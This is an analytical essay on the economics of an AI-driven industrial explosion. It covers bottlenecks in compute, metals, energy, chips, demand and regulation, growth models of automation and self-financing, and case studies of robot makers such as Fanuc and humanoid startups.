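Physical tasks may take much longer to automate than mental ones. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) applies the old observation that things people find effortless, such as walking and handling objects, take robots enormous amounts of computing. In the paper's worked example, physical work needs ten million times as much computing per hour as mental work. If the supply of computing grows by 22% a year in this example, machines can take over mental tasks after 11.5 years and physical tasks after 92.

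Those dates are not reliable. Bara starts with 10²² operations a year for the entire world, but a single eight-chip server of the kind in Binder's calculation can perform almost 10²⁴ a year. He seems to have used a figure per second as a figure per year, and correcting it reduces the 92 years to about six. His example also assumes only half a million workers, and with a billion the wait would be about 44 years, or 13 if computing doubled every year. The example shows how a large gap in computing needs could separate the two kinds of automation by decades, but someone would have to measure that gap on real factory tasks.

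### Ore, oil and electricity

Miners generally take the richest ore first, so as an economy grows they have to dig more rock for each ton of metal. Copper is the most worrying of the major metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would take about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates how much more mining equipment each ton would need:

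| Size of the economy (today = 1) | Copper in the ore being mined | Mining equipment per ton of copper (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.37% | 1.35 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

When ore contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Long before ore grades fall that low, manufacturers could switch most wiring and motors to aluminum, which is abundant. Iron is hardly a problem, because even the poorest ores contain about half as much iron as the best. Binder finds that the extra cost of mining metals would reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year.

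This leaves out materials that industry uses in small amounts. Cobalt is almost entirely a by-product of copper and nickel mining, so its supply can't expand on its own. A reader of Binder's essay calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces. Electronics makers would use less gold as its price rose, but someone would have to develop and test the substitutes.

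If ore were the bottleneck, metal prices would rise faster than the prices of manufactured goods, while output hardly grew and ore grades fell. If copper prices were high and each new motor contained more aluminum, that would mean aluminum was successfully replacing copper. The US Geological Survey publishes yearly figures for output and reserves, and mining companies report their ore grades.

Oil is a bigger problem than metals. People have already extracted roughly half of all recoverable oil, and Binder calculates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Firms can make liquid fuel from coal or natural gas, but burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. The alternative is to run nearly everything on electricity, which takes far more equipment per unit of energy. With factories running around the clock, and before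 he adds delays or consumption, Binder gets the following results:

| Energy source | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at current costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar power with batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

These reductions are larger than the one in Binder's main result, where more expensive mining and energy lower growth only to 0.70. If the solar economy had the same construction delays and consumption as the main calculation, its growth rate would be roughly 0.20, and output would take about five and a half years to triple. A fully automated economy that ran on today's solar panels could therefore narrowly miss the definition's five-year limit. Binder also agreed with a reader that four hours of battery storage would not be enough to supply power reliably. But panels and batteries are getting cheaper, and an economy could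 burn fossil fuels for its first few doublings.

In the next few years, the limit is more likely to be how fast companies can build power plants. Buyers can pay a lot to speed this up because power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data center, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. If the largest technology companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generation, the extra money would cover about 20 years of investment by turbine makers. High turbine prices and long delivery times would show that power equipment was scarce. If turbine makers then opened new factories, the shortage would probably be temporary.

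### Computer chips

Robots and data centers need advanced chips, and chip factories are among the hardest to build. In a comment on part 1 of Binder's series, a reader suggested that the difficulty of doubling production of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. He thought this difficulty might not stop the first doubling but could easily stop the fourth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, and that chipmakers could compensate for long construction times by starting more factories earlier. He acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that his broad industry categories could hide the problem.

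An input that makes up a small share of costs can still hold back growth. Data centers make up 0.5% of the fastest-growing mix in Binder's calculation. If they could not expand at all, the weak-link formula would limit output to 200 times its starting level with σ at 0.5, but to less than four times with σ at 0.2. The small share is reassuring only if firms can get by with fewer chips per robot.

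*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* is a post by someone with more than three years' experience deploying AI in chip factories. It estimates that if humanoid robots became available tomorrow, chip production would grow by only 8.4% to 9.1% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 7%. Production of the most advanced chips would grow by at most 18.2% a year instead of 14%, doubling about every four years. The post calls these figures a guess.

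Even if the guess is right, the number of working robots could grow faster than the number of chips. If advanced chip production grew 18% a year and better software halved the computing needed per task each year, each year's chips could do 2.4 times as much work as the previous year's. The bottleneck would become severe if software stopped improving.

The chip market in 2026 already shows some signs of a bottleneck. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, AI has driven chip prices up steeply, but the market is growing only 11% a year after adjusting for price changes, and growth in chipmaking equipment is low. TechInsights attributes only part of the price increase to a shortage. Equipment growth is the most useful of these figures to track, because chipmakers can't expand much without buying more machines. If equipment deliveries doubled, chip production could follow a year or two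 later.

### Who would buy the output

One of Binder's readers asked who would buy a car every other day. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, develops the same objection. It argues that if owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would soon outstrip consumption, profits would collapse, and the new factories would be as useless as empty housing developments in China.

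But companies also create demand when they buy steel, machine tools and robots to expand their robot factories. People can also keep consuming during fast growth. If output doubles every year and households always get a fifth of it, their consumption doubles every year too. They would probably want better homes, medicine and travel long before they wanted a hundred cars. As another reader pointed out, governments could also buy almost unlimited quantities of weapons in an arms race.

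The objection is stronger when it concerns investors' expectations. A private company builds a factory because it expects someone to pay for the output later. If investors doubt that, they could all cut back at once, and orders for machines would collapse even though the machines worked. The foundation describes such shortfalls as temporary and thinks governments can correct them with monetary and fiscal policy. But these shortfalls would still make growth uneven, and a two-year slump could easily hide an explosion from someone using a five-year test.

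Unlike a shortage of inputs, a shortage of demand makes machine prices and profits fall and unsold goods accumulate while factories stand partly idle. Falling prices alone are weak evidence of this, because machines that make machines should also make them cheaper. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity helps distinguish weak demand from falling costs. If prices fall while factories are busy and profitable, costs are probably falling, but if the factories are idle, they lack customers.

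### Permits and politics

Governments could stop an industrial explosion even if every machine worked, because they decide who may build a power station, open a mine or run a driverless truck on a public road. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* concludes that the United States is technically able to supply the gas and power that AI needs in the next few years, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

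How much a rule slows growth depends on whether it delays each factory or limits how many can be approved each year. If every permit takes two years, companies can apply two years before they need the site and still double their factories on schedule, provided they can predict where they will build. If an agency has the staff to approve only 50 factories a year, growth becomes linear, and the annual growth rate falls from 50% when there are 100 factories to 5% when there are 1,000.

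Erdil and Besiroglu review nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including regulation. They respond to doubts about whether societies could handle such growth by noting that China sustained growth of about 10% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation answers that China started from a much lower base. It compares rich countries to a car already going 60 miles an hour, for which the same kind of acceleration could be deadly. It also argues that overriding today's regulations would mean widespread violations of property rights.

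In a 2026 Forethought interview, Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable. As his example of two countries showed, one that reinvests less soon falls behind. Under the definition, an explosion need only happen in one region that makes a tenth of the world's manufactured goods, so a single permissive government might be enough to allow one. But that government would need imported chips and minerals, and countries that feared being overtaken could refuse to sell them. Countries could also agree on common limits, although these would be hard to maintain because breaking them would be so profitable.

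If regulation were the bottleneck, land with a permit would sell for far more than similar land without one, and finished equipment would sit unused until it was approved. Factories would also multiply much faster in places with looser rules. If growth were equally slow everywhere, regulation would be a less likely cause.

### Whether explosive growth depends on an exact number

The foundation also objects to the mathematics. In the simplest models of full automation, output is proportional to K^α, where K is all capital, including robots, and α is exactly 1. If α is even slightly lower, extra capital brings diminishing returns and growth eventually fades. If α is slightly higher, output becomes infinite. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and the foundation doubts that a real economy would meet it.

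Anyone judging whether an explosion is under way needs to know what happens over the next few doublings of capital. A small difference in α matters much less over that period than in the very long run, when the value of α decides what happens. If owners reinvest a constant share of output, each doubling of capital multiplies the growth rate by 2^(α−1), ignoring wear. The table starts with growth at 0.60 a year.

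| α | Growth after 3 doublings | Growth after 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.40 (roughly capital's share of American business income in 2023) | 0.17 | 0.009 |

With α at 0.90, capital is still doubling about every two years after it has grown a thousandfold. Fully automated production has constant returns to scale, which is a good reason to expect α to be close to 1. The bottlenecks above already include anything that reduces those returns, such as poorer ore.

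Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar dividing line. A number Φ measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself, and income becomes infinite if Φ is above 1. Below 1, income per person eventually grows at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1% a year, that is 19% a year for a Φ of 0.95 but only 4% for 0.80. A small change in Φ can therefore turn very fast growth into moderate growth. Their estimate based on past automation is 0.95, and in the simulation with that value, growth rises toward 19% so slowly that it is still below 3% decades from now.

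The foundation's criticism is stronger against models that rely on research. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth can keep accelerating with α as low as 0.68, because new ideas make up for the diminishing returns to capital. The foundation doubts that research would stay as productive, citing a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues that found American research productivity halves every 13 years. This dispute doesn't affect Binder's main calculation, which assumes no new ideas after full automation.

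Diminishing returns would show up as longer doubling times and less output per machine, even in factories running at full capacity with no shortage of materials. Anyone who sees slower growth should therefore check for specific shortages before attributing it to diminishing returns.

### What each bottleneck would look like

| Bottleneck | Sign in prices and quantities | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
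| Human-only tasks | A few occupations earn a rising share of the cost of machines, and human hours per machine stop falling | Wage surveys by occupation; audits of hours per robot |
| Minerals | Metal prices rise faster than machine prices, output is flat and ore grades fall | US Geological Survey; mining companies' reports |
| Oil and electricity | Fuel and power prices rise, and buyers wait years for turbines or grid connections | Energy statistics; grid operators' waiting lists; turbine makers' order books |
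| Chips | Chip prices rise steeply while production and equipment deliveries grow slowly | TechInsights and similar firms; equipment makers' sales reports |
| Demand | Prices and profits fall, unsold goods accumulate and factories stand idle | Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity; company accounts |
| Regulation | Permitted sites sell at a large premium, and growth is much faster where rules are looser | Permit records; land prices; comparisons between regions |
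| Diminishing returns | Output per machine falls as the number of machines grows, with no specific shortage | Physical output and equipment counts |

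## Recognizing the first years of a build-out

Even if none of these bottlenecks stops the build-out, total output will look fairly ordinary for the first few years, because automated factories start as a tiny part of the economy. Someone who waits for output to triple could easily be seven years late. Earlier signs will be which industries grow, who pays for the growth, and how people and machines divide the work.

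### How long a small automated sector takes to matter

Binder uses a simple model to estimate the delay. Investors build a group of fully automated factories inside an ordinary economy whose output, Y, stays constant. The factories reinvest everything they make, so their capital, K, grows at rate g. Each year they also receive a share i of the ordinary economy's output from outside. If they start from nothing, their capital after t years is

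K = (iY/g)(e^(gt) − 1).

If the factories need k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, they produce K/k. Total output has doubled when K/k equals Y, which happens after

t = (1/g)·ln(1 + gk/i) years.

The table uses a k of 3, roughly the ratio for the whole American economy, and three growth rates from Binder's earlier calculations.

| Share of output invested from outside | g = 0.32 | g = 0.59 | g = 1.0 |
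|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.6 years | 4.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 5% | 9.4 years | 6.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1% | 14.3 years | 8.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.1% | 21.5 years | 12.7 years | 8.0 years |

The outside share has little effect on the wait. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, cutting the share from 13% to 0.1% removes more than 99% of the outside money but less than triples the wait. If investors provide half as much, the factories need at most one more doubling to make up the difference, which takes 1.2 years. A government that discouraged investment to prevent an industrial explosion would therefore mostly delay it, unless it also kept the factories from reinvesting their own output.

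Americans now spend about 13% of GDP on buildings, equipment and housing, so the first row is an upper limit. It is also slightly inconsistent, because if all of that money went to automated factories, the ordinary economy couldn't replace its worn-out equipment and its output would fall. But a k of 3 is too high for factories that grow this fast. To grow at 0.59 from their own output, they must produce at least 59 cents a year for each dollar of capital, so k can't exceed 1.7. Using 1.7 would shorten the 4.5 years to 3.7.

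With 5% from outside and a growth rate of 0.59, the automated factories add only 2% to total output in the first year. After four years, total output is 27% higher than at the start. It grows by 12% in the fourth year, no faster than in a good year for a country catching up with richer ones. But the automated sector grows twelve-fold between the end of the first year and the end of the fourth. Total output triples in a little over seven years.

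### Which industries would grow first

The simple model leaves out the fact that machine tools must be made before anyone can buy them. Binder therefore also models the changeover industry by industry, using the 2017 American tables condensed to 71 industries. In this model, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and what new equipment to build. Households must be able to consume at least as much of everything as they do today, and foreign trade stays the same.

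The planner's exact goal makes little difference, because of a result called the turnpike theorem. On a long trip, it is usually fastest to take the highway, even if it is slightly out of the way, and leave it near the destination. Similarly, whether the planner wants more electricity or more shoes, it is fastest to shift the economy toward its fastest-growing mix of industries and make the desired goods at the end.

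In this model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States now makes very little of them compared with what rapid growth would require. Construction takes somewhat longer to double, and electricity and other utilities take the longest. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* likewise identifies energy as the sector that most limits growth with current technology.

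| Assumptions | Utilities reach 2 times today's output | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, today's factory hours | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at cost, today's hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Robots and computing at cost, around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The second doubling is much faster than the first because by then the economy has mostly finished shifting toward heavy industry.

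These figures assume that new equipment starts work immediately and that households never consume more than they do today. If factories run around the clock, if new capacity takes half a year to start work, and if the economy saves at most half its output, utilities double after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If the economy saves at most 30%, the two doublings take 5.3 and 3.2 years. Saving more than about 70% doesn't help, because the makers of capital goods can't expand any faster.

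In the 30% case, electricity output narrowly fails to double within the definition's five-year limit. The judge would not have to wait much longer, because output can be compared with any year up to five years earlier. Growth speeds up, so a five-year period that starts a little later would include a doubling.

In Binder's model, converting existing buildings and equipment saves at most a few months, because most of the country's roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets is either in use or, like housing, of little use to a factory builder. Conversions might matter more for robots. *Once robots can do physical jobs* estimates that converted car factories might be able to make a billion robots a year in under five years, and compares this to carmakers' switch to tanks and planes in the Second World War. Binder's model has only about 20 million robots in total after four years. The estimates conflict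 less than they seem to, because Binder's planner builds only as many robots as growing industries can use, while the billion-a-year figure is what car factories could make if there were buyers.

Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years while demand was high, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, and none of them started an industrial explosion. Fast growth in robot production would be stronger evidence of an explosion if the industries that supply robot makers grew too. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* describes such a supply chain for computer chips, which require chip factories, which require refined silicon.

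The dates in Binder's model are less reliable than the order. The model starts on the day when machines can do every job, and investors respond at once. In reality, people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a relatively gradual start. Early automated construction might also be slow while builders learned how to do it. But industry may already have shifted toward capital goods by the time full automation is possible, which would save time. In either case, machinery would still have to grow much more than electricity to reach the fastest-growing mix, which is the reason for the order.

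### Prices, hiring and investment

Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise early in an industrial explosion. Higher prices would make it profitable to restart idle factories, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Factory employment would therefore be a poor early test. For example, if machine production tripled and each machine took half as much human work to make, employment in machine-making would rise by 50%.

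Jobs may disappear slowly even after machines can do most tasks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) assumes that each job consists of several core tasks and needs a person until machines can do all of them. If machines can do 90% of tasks, and these are spread randomly across jobs, the probability that a job with ten core tasks still needs a person is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. When machines can do 99% of tasks, the probability is still about 10%.

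Wages are no better as an early sign. In the same model, adding robots raises total wages if people and robots are poor enough substitutes, and lowers them otherwise. With capital's share of income at 40%, the threshold is an elasticity of substitution of 2.5. Total wages could also fall while average pay in the remaining jobs rose.

The share of GDP that goes to investment, about 18% in the United States, is probably the best early sign in the national accounts. In Binder's model, if factories run around the clock and household consumption grows at a realistic rate, investment takes about 40% to 50% of output for at least the first two years. The increase would show up long before electricity doubled. Observers would also need to check what the money was spent on, since a housing or office boom would raise the share too.

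Capacity utilization, the share of existing capacity in use, should also rise early, because running existing machines at night is the quickest way to make more goods. In Binder's model, this brings the first doubling of electricity forward by almost two years. Once factories run day and night, however, they can only grow by adding equipment, so a boom that ends at that point was never self-reinforcing.

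### When AI directs human workers

AI might raise industrial output a great deal before robots can replace many factory workers, because it could improve how factories run without better robots. Davidson and Hadshar call this stage "AI-directed human labour". Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and an AI system would watch their work and tell them how to do it better. It could also improve the layout of factories and coordinate thousands of people on a complicated project.

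Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about ten-fold in this stage:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to physical work |

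The three gains multiply to 12, rounded down to 10. The estimate is probably too high. Top firms are productive partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and space, and ten times as much output would take far more steel and electricity. A power station already runs with few workers, and directing them better would not produce much more power.

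The estimate may also be too low. A reader commenting on the note relayed David Manheim's objection that Davidson and Hadshar assume worker productivity follows a normal distribution. He thinks it is more realistic that a few workers are many times better than the rest, in which case bringing everyone up to their level would add much more. That larger gain depends on whether the best workers are better because of what they know, which an AI could tell other people, or because of strength and practice, which it couldn't.

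A ten-fold rise within five years should not count as an industrial explosion, even though it would be growth of 58% a year, faster than nearly any threshold in this debate. It would be a one-time gain. Once everyone works about as well as a person can, further growth again requires more people, because the machines are not yet multiplying without them.

A careless judge could still count it as an industrial explosion. If output rises ten-fold with twice as many workers, the human hours needed to build each machine fall by 80%. Under the rule suggested earlier for auditing hours, people would be doing only a fifth of the work the old methods needed, and machines would seem to have taken over the rest.

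Updating the baseline to account for AI direction solves this problem. Suppose a robot took 100 human hours to make before AI direction and takes 20 with it, using the same equipment. If that later falls to 12 hours, people do 12% of the work by the original baseline but 60% by the new one, so machines have not yet taken over most of it. An auditor could find the new baseline by studying factories that adopted AI direction without buying new machines.

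This stage still matters for judging whether an explosion is under way, because an industry ten times larger could build the first automated factories much faster. The end of the stage may be hard to identify. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over gradually, with people doing a shrinking set of tasks at which they are still relatively good. For some time, new machines designed for robots would work alongside older ones that people operate.

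### When machines pay for their own expansion

At first, people outside the automated sector have to pay for its factories, partly with savings from wages. If automation reduces wages, it also reduces those savings and could slow its own expansion. Edhan and Hellman ask when automation no longer needs savings from wages, a point they call "automation breakaway". Automation then finances itself, with income from machines paying for both their upkeep and further automation.

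They divide the machines into ordinary physical capital and "artificial labour", meaning robots and AI that do work people would otherwise do. The condition compares what the owners save with what the process costs:

B = s_K·Y_K + s_A·Y_A − T.

Y_K is the income from physical capital and Y_A is the income from artificial labor, while s_K and s_A are the shares of those incomes that the owners save. T is the lowest cost of maintaining all the machines and software and automating more tasks at a chosen pace. Breakaway has happened when B is at least zero.

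The paper gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Owners save half their income from machines, and workers save a tenth of their wages.

| $ billion a year | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Income from physical capital | 40 | 40 |
| Income from artificial labor | 15 | 30 |
| Wages | 45 | 30 |
| Total output | 100 | 100 |
| Saved from machine income | 27.5 | 35 |
| Saved from wages | 4.5 | 3 |
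| Cost of upkeep and further automation (T) | 31 | 34 |
| Surplus without savings from wages (B) | −3.5 | 1 |

In the early year, total savings are $32 billion and cover the cost, but only because workers contribute. Later, machine income covers it alone.

Total output is the same in both columns, so breakaway came from a shift in income toward the owners of machines. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can bring breakaway closer even while it reduces output. If the next round of automation cut output to $96 billion but raised machine income to $73 billion, owners would save $36.5 billion instead of $35 billion. Automation could therefore help to finance more robots even when the robots are worse than the workers they replace.

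Breakaway can also be temporary. It lasts only if each further step of automation generates at least as much extra saving as it adds to the cost. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of automating at a steady pace is proportional to 1/(1 − β), where β is the share of tasks that machines already do. This cost is five times as high at 90% as at 50%, and ten times as high at 99% as at 90%. Edhan and Hellman note that the pace required may slow as fewer tasks remain, which would reduce the cost.

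Financial independence can come before technical independence. In the later column, people still earn $30 billion because production still depends on their work, but adding machines no longer requires their savings. Technical independence can also come first. The automated factories in the first section could copy themselves without workers, but if their owners sold three-quarters of the output to households, the rest would only replace what wore out, and the factories would need outside money to expand.

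For a whole country, B is weak evidence of an industrial explosion, because an economy with hardly any robots could pass the test if its owners saved most of their profits and automated slowly. The test is more useful for the automated sector alone, where it can be combined with the simple growth model from the start of this section. In that model, the share of the sector's investment that comes from outside is e^(−gt), so it halves with every doubling time.

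| Years since the sector began | Outside share if g = 0.59 | Outside share if g = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 79% |
| 3 | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 32% |

Company accounts show how much robot makers and their suppliers invest, and how much of that money comes from new loans and shares. If outsiders still provided most of the money after five years, the factories would probably be growing mainly because investors kept paying for them. But the outside share could also stay high while the sector's own profits grew, if increasingly enthusiastic investors put in more each year instead of the constant amount the model assumes. The judge should therefore also check whether those profits are growing.

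A fall in outside funding is not conclusive evidence either. Edhan and Hellman find that investors may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still worth using, because they expect wages to shrink.

### The order in which the signs should appear

The table counts years from the point when machines can do all the work of making capital goods. The electricity and robot dates come from Binder's model. For electricity, the model includes construction delays and realistic saving. The other dates are rougher.

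| Year | Expected signs | If they don't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Output per worker jumps in factories with little new equipment | AI may have moved straight to robots |
| 0–1 | Machinery prices rise, idle factories restart, factories hire, and investment climbs from 18% of GDP toward 40% | Investors may doubt the machines or be unable to get permits |
| 1–2 | Output of machinery and metals doubles; the automated sector pays for about half its own investment | Machine makers may lack parts or skilled workers |
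| 2–4 | Robots reach the tens of millions; human hours per machine fall well below the AI-directed baseline | Growth may still depend on hiring |
| 4–5 | Electricity generation doubles, and the full definition can be met | Turbines, grid connections or permits may be the bottleneck |
| 6–9 | Electricity doubles again, in roughly half to two-thirds of the time | Growth may have been a one-time rise |

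People may disagree for years about when year 0 was, so it would be more practical to count from when machinery output first doubles. Electricity output should then double about three years later. If machinery output doubled in 2031 but electricity output had grown only 15% by 2036, either a bottleneck had stopped the process or the machinery boom had another cause.

Growth in a different order would suggest something other than an industrial explosion. If electricity generation surged while output of machinery and metals hardly grew, the likely explanation would be data centers or electric cars. If robot production soared but factories used the robots to make consumer goods, machinery output would rise briefly and then level off.

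## Telling it apart from ordinary automation and a boom in one industry

A robot plant that runs all night without staff or a machinery industry that doubles its output in two years could be an early sign of an industrial explosion, but both also have ordinary explanations. Automation has been reducing the human work in each product for two centuries, while people have continued to build the factories and make many of the parts. A boom can also make one industry grow very fast, mostly because its companies outbid other industries for workers, materials and machines.

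### How to test for each

Ordinary automation is easiest to recognize when an industry tries to expand quickly. Suppose a robot plant makes 12,000 robots a year with only 5 hours of human work per robot, but building and equipping a second such plant takes 2 million hours of work by construction crews, machine-tool makers and electricians. The table adds both kinds of work together and divides the total by the number of robots made in a year.

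| Growth in capacity per year | Hours running the plant | Hours building new plants | Human hours per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 0 | 5 |
| 5% | 60,000 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 30% | 60,000 | 600,000 | 55 |
| 100% | 60,000 | 2,000,000 | 172 |

At ordinary growth rates, this industry looks almost fully automated. To double every year, it would need 172 hours of human work per robot and would probably run short of builders. If machines also built the plants, it would need only about 5 hours per robot at any growth rate. So if human hours per robot rise when the industry grows faster, people are still building the plants.

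A boom in one industry makes other industries that need the same inputs pay more for them and produce less, while total output of those inputs rises slowly. It also helps to check where the new machines go, because robots in foundries, machine-tool shops and transformer factories add to the capacity to build more factories, while those in car and phone plants mostly add to the output of cars and phones.

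### Fanuc, whose robots have made robots for decades

The Japanese company Fanuc is the world's largest maker of industrial robots. Fanuc America's *FANUC announces production of its one millionth robot* (2023) presents the company's use of its own robots to make robots as an advantage. According to Fanuc's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025), a Fanuc factory began machining parts at night without staff in 1980, and by 2002 its robot cells could run unattended for 720 hours (30 days). GE's *More robots more jobs* describes a crowd of visitors stopping to stare at a single worker during an open house at Fanuc's site near Mount Fuji, where more than 2,700 robots worked in 20 factories.

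Fanuc gives no overall percentage for the work it has automated, but Fanuc's *Introduction of Factories* goes through the plants one by one:

| Product | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Servo amplifiers, which power the motors | Every step from mounting circuit boards to testing | No production step listed |
| Parts for robots and machine tools | Machining for long periods, including nights and weekends | Some inspection |
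| Finished robots | Transport to the test area and testing | Fanuc does not list assembly among the automated steps |
| Spindles for machine tools | Part of the assembly | The rest of the assembly, alongside the robots |
| Heavy parts of molding and wire-cutting machines | Part of the assembly | The rest of the assembly, alongside the robots |

Fanuc's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* adds that checking screws and looking for visible defects are still hard to automate. These plants are probably as close to unstaffed production as any long-running robot maker has come, but they cover only part of the supply chain, because Fanuc buys parts from many outside suppliers. Fanuc also employs 10,113 people, according to Google's finance listing, to design, make, sell and service its machines.

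Fanuc's growth has been ordinary. It developed its first robot in 1974 and took until 2017 to make 500,000, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Fanuc marks production of 500,000th industrial robot* (2017). It reached a million in 2023. Fanuc made the second half-million in a little under six years, averaging about 7,000 robots a month, compared with a capacity of 6,000 a month in 2017. A new factory was due to raise that capacity to 11,000 in 2018, but Fanuc was making only about 8,000 a month when it reached 750,000 robots, according to *FANUC produces 750,000th robot* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. Fanuc (2026) forecast that sales would grow 6% in the year to March 2027.

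Decades of robots making robots produced no explosion because robots were never the scarce input. At 8,000 robots a month, Fanuc would need about ten days to make another 2,700, as many as those 20 factories use. The two figures come from different years, so this is a rough estimate, but the conclusion would hold even if it were wrong by a factor of ten. To double production, Fanuc would also need buildings, machine tools, bought-in parts, staff and, above all, customers, since more than a quarter of its capacity was idle.

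Carmakers and their suppliers are Fanuc's largest group of customers, so only a tiny share of its robots goes back into making robots. A company can automate its own assembly almost completely and still grow no faster than its customers' demand.

Chiang (2026), in *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook as costs and supply bottlenecks weigh*, reported that orders in Fanuc's first quarter rose 37% from a year earlier to a record 281.9 billion yen, but the company raised its full-year operating profit forecast by only about 3%. Higher costs and supply bottlenecks held profits back. Fanuc's own manufacturing is automated, but it still seems to have to wait for other firms. The case for an industrial explosion would be stronger if Fanuc's output caught up with its orders within a year or so and its suppliers added few workers.

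### Humanoids that work where people build them

Several makers of humanoid robots say their robots already help in their own factories or soon will. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) describes a plant in Hayward, California, in a section titled "Robots Building Robots". The robots there stock parts for human assembly technicians and do basic warehouse work. Conventional machines wind the motor coils and weld the batteries, as similar machines do in many other factories.

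1X employs more than 200 people at the plant and is working toward a capacity of 10,000 robots a year. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is about 40 hours of factory work per robot at full capacity, or 400 if the plant makes only 1,000 a year. Neither figure includes the suppliers' work. A robot that carries parts probably saves some of those hours, but 1X doesn't report how many.

Figure, another American maker, went from building one humanoid robot a day to one an hour in less than 120 days. It credits production software, dedicated lines, and better parts from hundreds of suppliers. The robots go to research, data collection, and trials of housework and commercial jobs. The company does not mention any that assemble other robots, although Xataka On's *Figure develops a system for large scale production of humanoid robots* had earlier reported a plan to use them that way. Figure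 has demonstrated the hourly pace, but that is not a year's output. A line that ran at that pace nonstop for a year would make 8,760 robots. That is 25 times the 350 or so that Figure had delivered by then, but fewer than the 12,000 a year given in *BotQ*, Figure's announcement of the factory.

A production line that opened in Guangdong, China, in March 2026 can finish a humanoid robot every 30 minutes. *Automated factory capable of building 1 robot every 30 minutes opens* (CnTechPost, 2026) puts its capacity at more than 10,000 a year, and *Automated humanoids production line in place* (Qiu, 2026) describes movable workstations and automated vehicles that deliver parts. The line's speed doesn't show how many workers it needs. Car plants, for example, finish a car every minute or two but employ thousands of people.

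Hyundai's timetable is informative because it gives separate dates for making robots and using them. The company plans to produce 30,000 humanoids a year by 2028 and to train them to assemble vehicle components by 2030, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). If it keeps to that schedule, people and older machines will have to do most of the assembly between 2028 and 2030.

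The best measurements so far come from customers' factories. IIoT World (2026) reports that Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, has worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if each hour replaced an hour of human work, the total would equal about 33 years of one full-time employee's work. At one of the sites, a South Carolina plant, Digit handles parts for bearings. A robot there matters more than another one in a phone factory because nearly every machine needs bearings. On a Chinese electronics line, Agibot's G2 humanoid ran for 140 hours with a 99.9% success rate. If it performed one operation a minute, it would have failed about every 17 hours, so someone would have had to be nearby.

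A factory could measure how much labor its robots replace by running the same line with and without them in alternate weeks and counting all the human hours per good unit, including time spent fixing the robots' mistakes. This would show whether the factory needs fewer people, which can't be judged from a video of a robot fitting a part once.

Humanoids may also be the wrong machines to watch. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler argues that mass production depends on chains of simple machines that each repeat one motion. If such a machine costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, it does 1,000 times as much work per dollar. Drexler thinks the decisive step is to automate the design and construction of these specialized machines. He considers their final assembly one of the least important tasks to automate, because factories rarely do it. That is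 true today, but an industry that doubled every year would constantly be setting up new production lines, and the table at the start of this section shows how much human work that could take.

### Why a six-month doubling time can mislead

Production of humanoid robots is growing faster than almost anything else in manufacturing. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production had been doubling since 2022. The last column extends each trend by one year.

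| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Extra units the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 48,000 |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 105,000 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 50,000 |
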